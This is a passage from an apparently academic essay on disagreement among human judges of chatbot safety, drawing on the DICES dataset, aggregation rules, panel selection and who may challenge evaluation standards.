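Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself, because it expresses the diversity of human values. They cite an analysis of two datasets of preferences between AI answers. Judges disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

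Xu and colleagues define human label variation as legitimate disagreement, so their argument doesn't cover mistakes, and they admit that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced much of the disagreement to judges' stable tendencies rather than random lapses, but those tendencies may include repeated mistakes, so consistency alone doesn't show that a disagreement is legitimate.

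### A large panel judges a chatbot

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked unusually many people to judge the same chatbot replies. In the main part of the study, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. They later removed 19 judges for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, leaving 104 verdicts on each conversation. The second part had 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 of 173 people in India and the United States.

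The judges in the main part answered 16 questions on topics such as dangerous content, unfair bias, misinformation and political endorsements. A single "yes" made the verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". This rule makes "unsafe" verdicts easy to produce. If a judge wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, they would label about 28% of harmless conversations "unsafe".

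Safety experts at the company also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the majority's verdict in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. The experts may have noticed dangers that others missed. But they also write the guidelines for judges, so they may just have applied a stricter standard.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one conversation that divided the panel. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 judges, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black judges, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White judges. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against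 Black Americans explains the gap. That is plausible, but they chose the example as an illustration, and both percentages are imprecise because the groups are small.

Across both parts of the dataset, neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a clear difference for most groups, but some combinations of the two did. For example, East Asian women called conversations unsafe much less often than White men did, while South Asian women did so more often. The results for age are hard to use because the paper's text says older judges gave fewer "safe" verdicts, while a figure caption says they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

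Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement with everyone else

A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. In the main part of DICES, White men had the highest value, 1.26, and it was the only one still significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They preferred "safe" to "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with less than two to one for the whole panel. However, the group contained only nine people. Agreement was low within every group, with an alpha of at most 0.24, so a judge's ethnicity and gender are of little help in predicting a particular verdict.

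A later study of AI-generated images, with a larger panel, also found small differences. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 judges from 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. A woman's harm score had a 55% chance of being higher than a man's, where 50% would mean no difference. For Black and White judges, the figure was 57%.

### What the judges disagreed about

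In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why the DICES judges disagreed, without interviewing them. They first had an AI model record what happened in each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the chatbot changes the subject". They then used an algorithm to find short rules that reproduced each judge's verdicts, for example that a conversation is unsafe if two particular things both happen. Finally, they compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

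Some judges apparently called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, although they were instructed to judge only the chatbot's reply. This is a mistake, and clearer instructions should prevent it. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. The experts labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think that the guidelines were unclear and that the objection to changing the subject has merit.

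Age groups also seemed to differ in their priorities. In one conversation, the user says the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older judges were more likely to accept it.

These explanations are only inferences. A rule can reproduce someone's verdicts without being the reason for them, and with 350 conversations several rules may fit about equally well. Oesterling and colleagues also point out that unclear guidelines and conflicting values are hard to separate, because clarifying a guideline often requires choosing between values.

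### Publishing every verdict

The simplest way to avoid hiding a disagreement is to publish every judge's verdict. Xu and colleagues give the example of HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings of AI answers. Its developers first released only the average of several people's scores and later added the individual scores. With individual scores, other researchers can calculate whatever summary they need or look for the causes of disagreement.

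Developers can also test a model against the whole distribution of verdicts. Suppose 60% of judges call a reply safe and 40% call it unsafe, while an AI judge predicts an even split. One common measure adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, here 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, where 0 is a perfect score. A test against the majority's verdict would treat this reply the same as one that every judge called safe.

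We can't infer much from a few judges about how others would judge. If two out of three randomly chosen clinicians call a reply unsafe, the share of all such clinicians who would agree could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. If 61 out of 104 call it unsafe, the range narrows to roughly 49% to 68%. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 judges for yes-or-no verdicts, so that a clear majority has a chance to emerge.

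### Naming the standard or the judges

An evaluator can still make a relativised claim, which names the standard or group of judges it depends on. "This reply is unsafe" might become "this reply is unsafe by the company's guideline" or "most of these clinicians rejected this reply". Other people can check either of these claims, even if they can never agree on whether the reply is unsafe.

The two claims need different evidence. For the first, the evaluator needs people who know the guideline and apply it consistently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that when five trained experts rated AI-generated images, about four of them gave the same rating on average. Five people guessing between two answers would average 3.4, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. For the second claim, the evaluator needs a fair sample of those clinicians, and training them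 all to follow one guideline would change the judgements the sample is meant to measure.

The claim should also state the question the judges were asked, because a small change in wording can alter the answers. Rastogi and colleagues asked judges how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. From the first question to the second, the chance that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 55% to 52%, and the chance that a Black judge gave a higher score than a White judge fell from 57% to 53%. People who react differently to an image may still make similar guesses about how others will react.

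A claim about a group also shouldn't suggest that its members are unanimous. For example, 70% of the Black judges called the reply about the lynching tree unsafe, so writing "Black judges consider it unsafe" would leave out the other 30%. An average score can mislead too, because it may match nobody's opinion, as Jafari and colleagues found with their three psychiatrists.

### Choosing a rule for combining verdicts

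Developers often need a single verdict on each reply, for example to decide which replies to block. They then have to choose an aggregation rule, which turns several verdicts into one. Suppose three judges read 100 replies from each of two chatbots. The first chatbot has 20 replies that exactly one judge flags as unsafe, 7 that exactly two flag, and 3 that all three flag.

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
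|---|---|---|
| Flagged by no judge | 70 | 82 |
| Flagged by one judge | 20 | 5 |
| Flagged by two judges | 7 | 5 |
| Flagged by three judges | 3 | 8 |
| Unsafe if any judge flags it | 30 | 18 |
| Unsafe if a majority flags it | 10 | 13 |
| Unsafe only if all three flag it | 3 | 8 |

The first chatbot has 30, 10 or 3 unsafe replies, depending on the rule. The second chatbot looks safer if one flag is enough, but the first looks safer under the other two rules. Each company could truthfully claim to have the safer chatbot if it chose its rule after seeing the verdicts, so an evaluator should choose the rule beforehand and explain the choice.

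The choice of rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so reading the verdicts more closely cannot show which rule is right. Suppose someone later measures the outcomes and finds that nine of the first chatbot's replies were dangerous: two of those with one flag, four of those with two and all three with three. The last three columns of the next table give each rule's total penalty, counting 1 for each harmless reply blocked and 20, 3 or 0.5, depending on the column, for each dangerous reply let through.

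| Rule | Dangerous replies let through | Harmless replies blocked | Cost at 20 | Cost at 3 | Cost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Majority | 2 | 3 | 43 | 9 | 4 |
| All three | 6 | 0 | 120 | 18 | 3 |

Each rule is the best choice under one of these weightings of missed dangers against wrongly blocked answers. Requiring only one flag makes sense if a missed danger could mean a death. Requiring three might suit a filter for mild swearing, where blocking a useful answer may be worse than letting a rude word through. Two developers could accept all the measurements and still choose different rules because they weigh these errors differently.

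The number of judges matters too. If each judge independently flags 10% of harmless replies, the any-judge rule blocks 27% of them with three judges and 65% with ten. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example with AI judges that screened people for depression from interviews. Among the more accurate judges, two disagreed on 40% of the people, but in a group of ten at least one dissented on 94%. Requiring unanimity from a larger panel therefore makes the standard for flagging a reply much stricter.

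### Splitting the disputed word

An evaluator can also split a disputed word into separate claims, as with "unsafe" in the example of the reply that never mentions suicide. Anyone can confirm that the chatbot in the flat Earth conversation never corrected the user. Whether such replies leave users more convinced that the Earth is flat is a factual question, which researchers could answer by comparing them with polite corrections. People would still have to decide whether a chatbot should correct a harmless falsehood when the user hasn't asked it to.

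Oesterling and colleagues separated facts from interpretation in a similar way when they recorded what each conversation contained before looking at who had called it unsafe. This separation works less well when judges dispute even the description. One judge may think the chatbot encouraged the user's belief that the Earth is flat, while another thinks it was only being polite. An evaluator can then ask a more specific question, such as whether the chatbot said anything that implies the Earth is flat.

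### Are these answers evasive?

A parent who asks whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager may want to know whether it is likely to cause harm, not what 104 raters thought of it. A claim that the chatbot is safe according to those raters, or by a particular guideline, doesn't answer that question. The evaluator should look for evidence about outcomes or admit that there is none. A claim of safety by a guideline is especially weak when the company selling the chatbot wrote the guideline.

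But part of the parent's question may have no single answer, such as how much crude humour a teenager should see. If informed parents can disagree about that without any of them being mistaken, the best the evaluator can do is describe the humour and report what different parents think of it. A parent who knows which of those parents share their views can learn more from this than from one overall rating.

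A company must decide whether to release a chatbot even when its judges disagree. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but records the dissenting opinions. Later courts can use those opinions, and a company could likewise return to a dissent if users were harmed. The comparison works only if the company's judges give reasons, because a ticked box contains no argument to reconsider. Rastogi and colleagues let their judges explain their ratings and received 5,372 comments.

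Some disagreement is error, and retaining it for the sake of diversity would make a finding worse. But it is difficult to remove careless judges without also removing people who sincerely disagree. Homan and colleagues flagged judges who gave the same answer repeatedly, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected their answers before excluding anyone. Flagging people for frequent disagreement is risky because it can also catch sincere dissenters. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks with known answers, which are safer.

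### Whoever picks the judges

The choice of judges can decide the result even if every judge is careful and sincere. On a large panel of only Black and White Americans, with each group judging the lynching conversation in the same proportions as that group did in DICES, a majority would call it unsafe if more than about two-fifths of the panel were Black, and not otherwise. Someone who knew this could pick a panel to get the verdict they wanted.

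Evaluators can make this harder by deciding in advance whose opinion the claim is about. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from opinion surveys, such as defining the target population, setting quotas and giving more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. They also cite an analysis that found that, after 2022, developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their judges were. Without that information, nobody else can check whether a different panel would have reached a different verdict.

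Survey methods don't determine which population matters, though. A company could count all its users equally, or give more weight to the people a reply might hurt. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers in each group, which makes the groups easier to compare but doesn't represent the American public. Quotas for ethnicity, age and gender also can't guarantee a variety of opinions, because people within each group disagreed so much. As with disputed weightings, an evaluator can at least check whether the result stays the same across several defensible panels.

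### Who may challenge the standard?

Even a well-chosen panel answers questions that somebody else wrote. In DICES, a conversation could count as "unsafe" because the chatbot promoted a brand or a celebrity, even if the judge thought this harmless. Judges could choose "other" to report an unlisted concern, but that option gave them no direct way to argue that a listed concern did not belong.

Longino holds that a community is objective to the degree that criticism can change its beliefs. This suggests that evaluators should go further and let outsiders challenge the questions, the guideline and the aggregation rule. For example, the judges who objected when the chatbot changed the subject disagreed with the experts' labels, but they may also have found a gap in the guideline. Counting their verdicts shows only that they were outvoted, while an evaluator who asks for their reasons and has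 to answer them publicly might improve the guideline.

Branford and Kraft (2026) give a further reason to open up these decisions in *The Benchmark Trap*. Once many people use a benchmark, they come to treat its answers as facts. For example, developers widely adopted one company's automatic toxicity scores as the standard measure of hateful language, despite the scores' known biases. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all. Another study they discuss found that elite Western institutions created most of the popular question-answering benchmarks, so the people who live with such standards often had no part in writing them.

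However many people take part, they cannot establish by discussion whether a reply led to more suicide attempts. Somebody must also decide which objections deserve an answer, and that person has much the same power as the person who picks the judges. If the company keeps this power and can ignore every objection, consulting outsiders may only make its standard look more legitimate than it is.

Critics may also want incompatible things. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a concern counts if any group has it. But their method identifies only rules for classifying a conversation as unsafe, so a group can add a prohibition but never remove one. Such a policy could stop a history student from discussing lynching with a chatbot, and the student, too, would need a way to challenge the prohibition.
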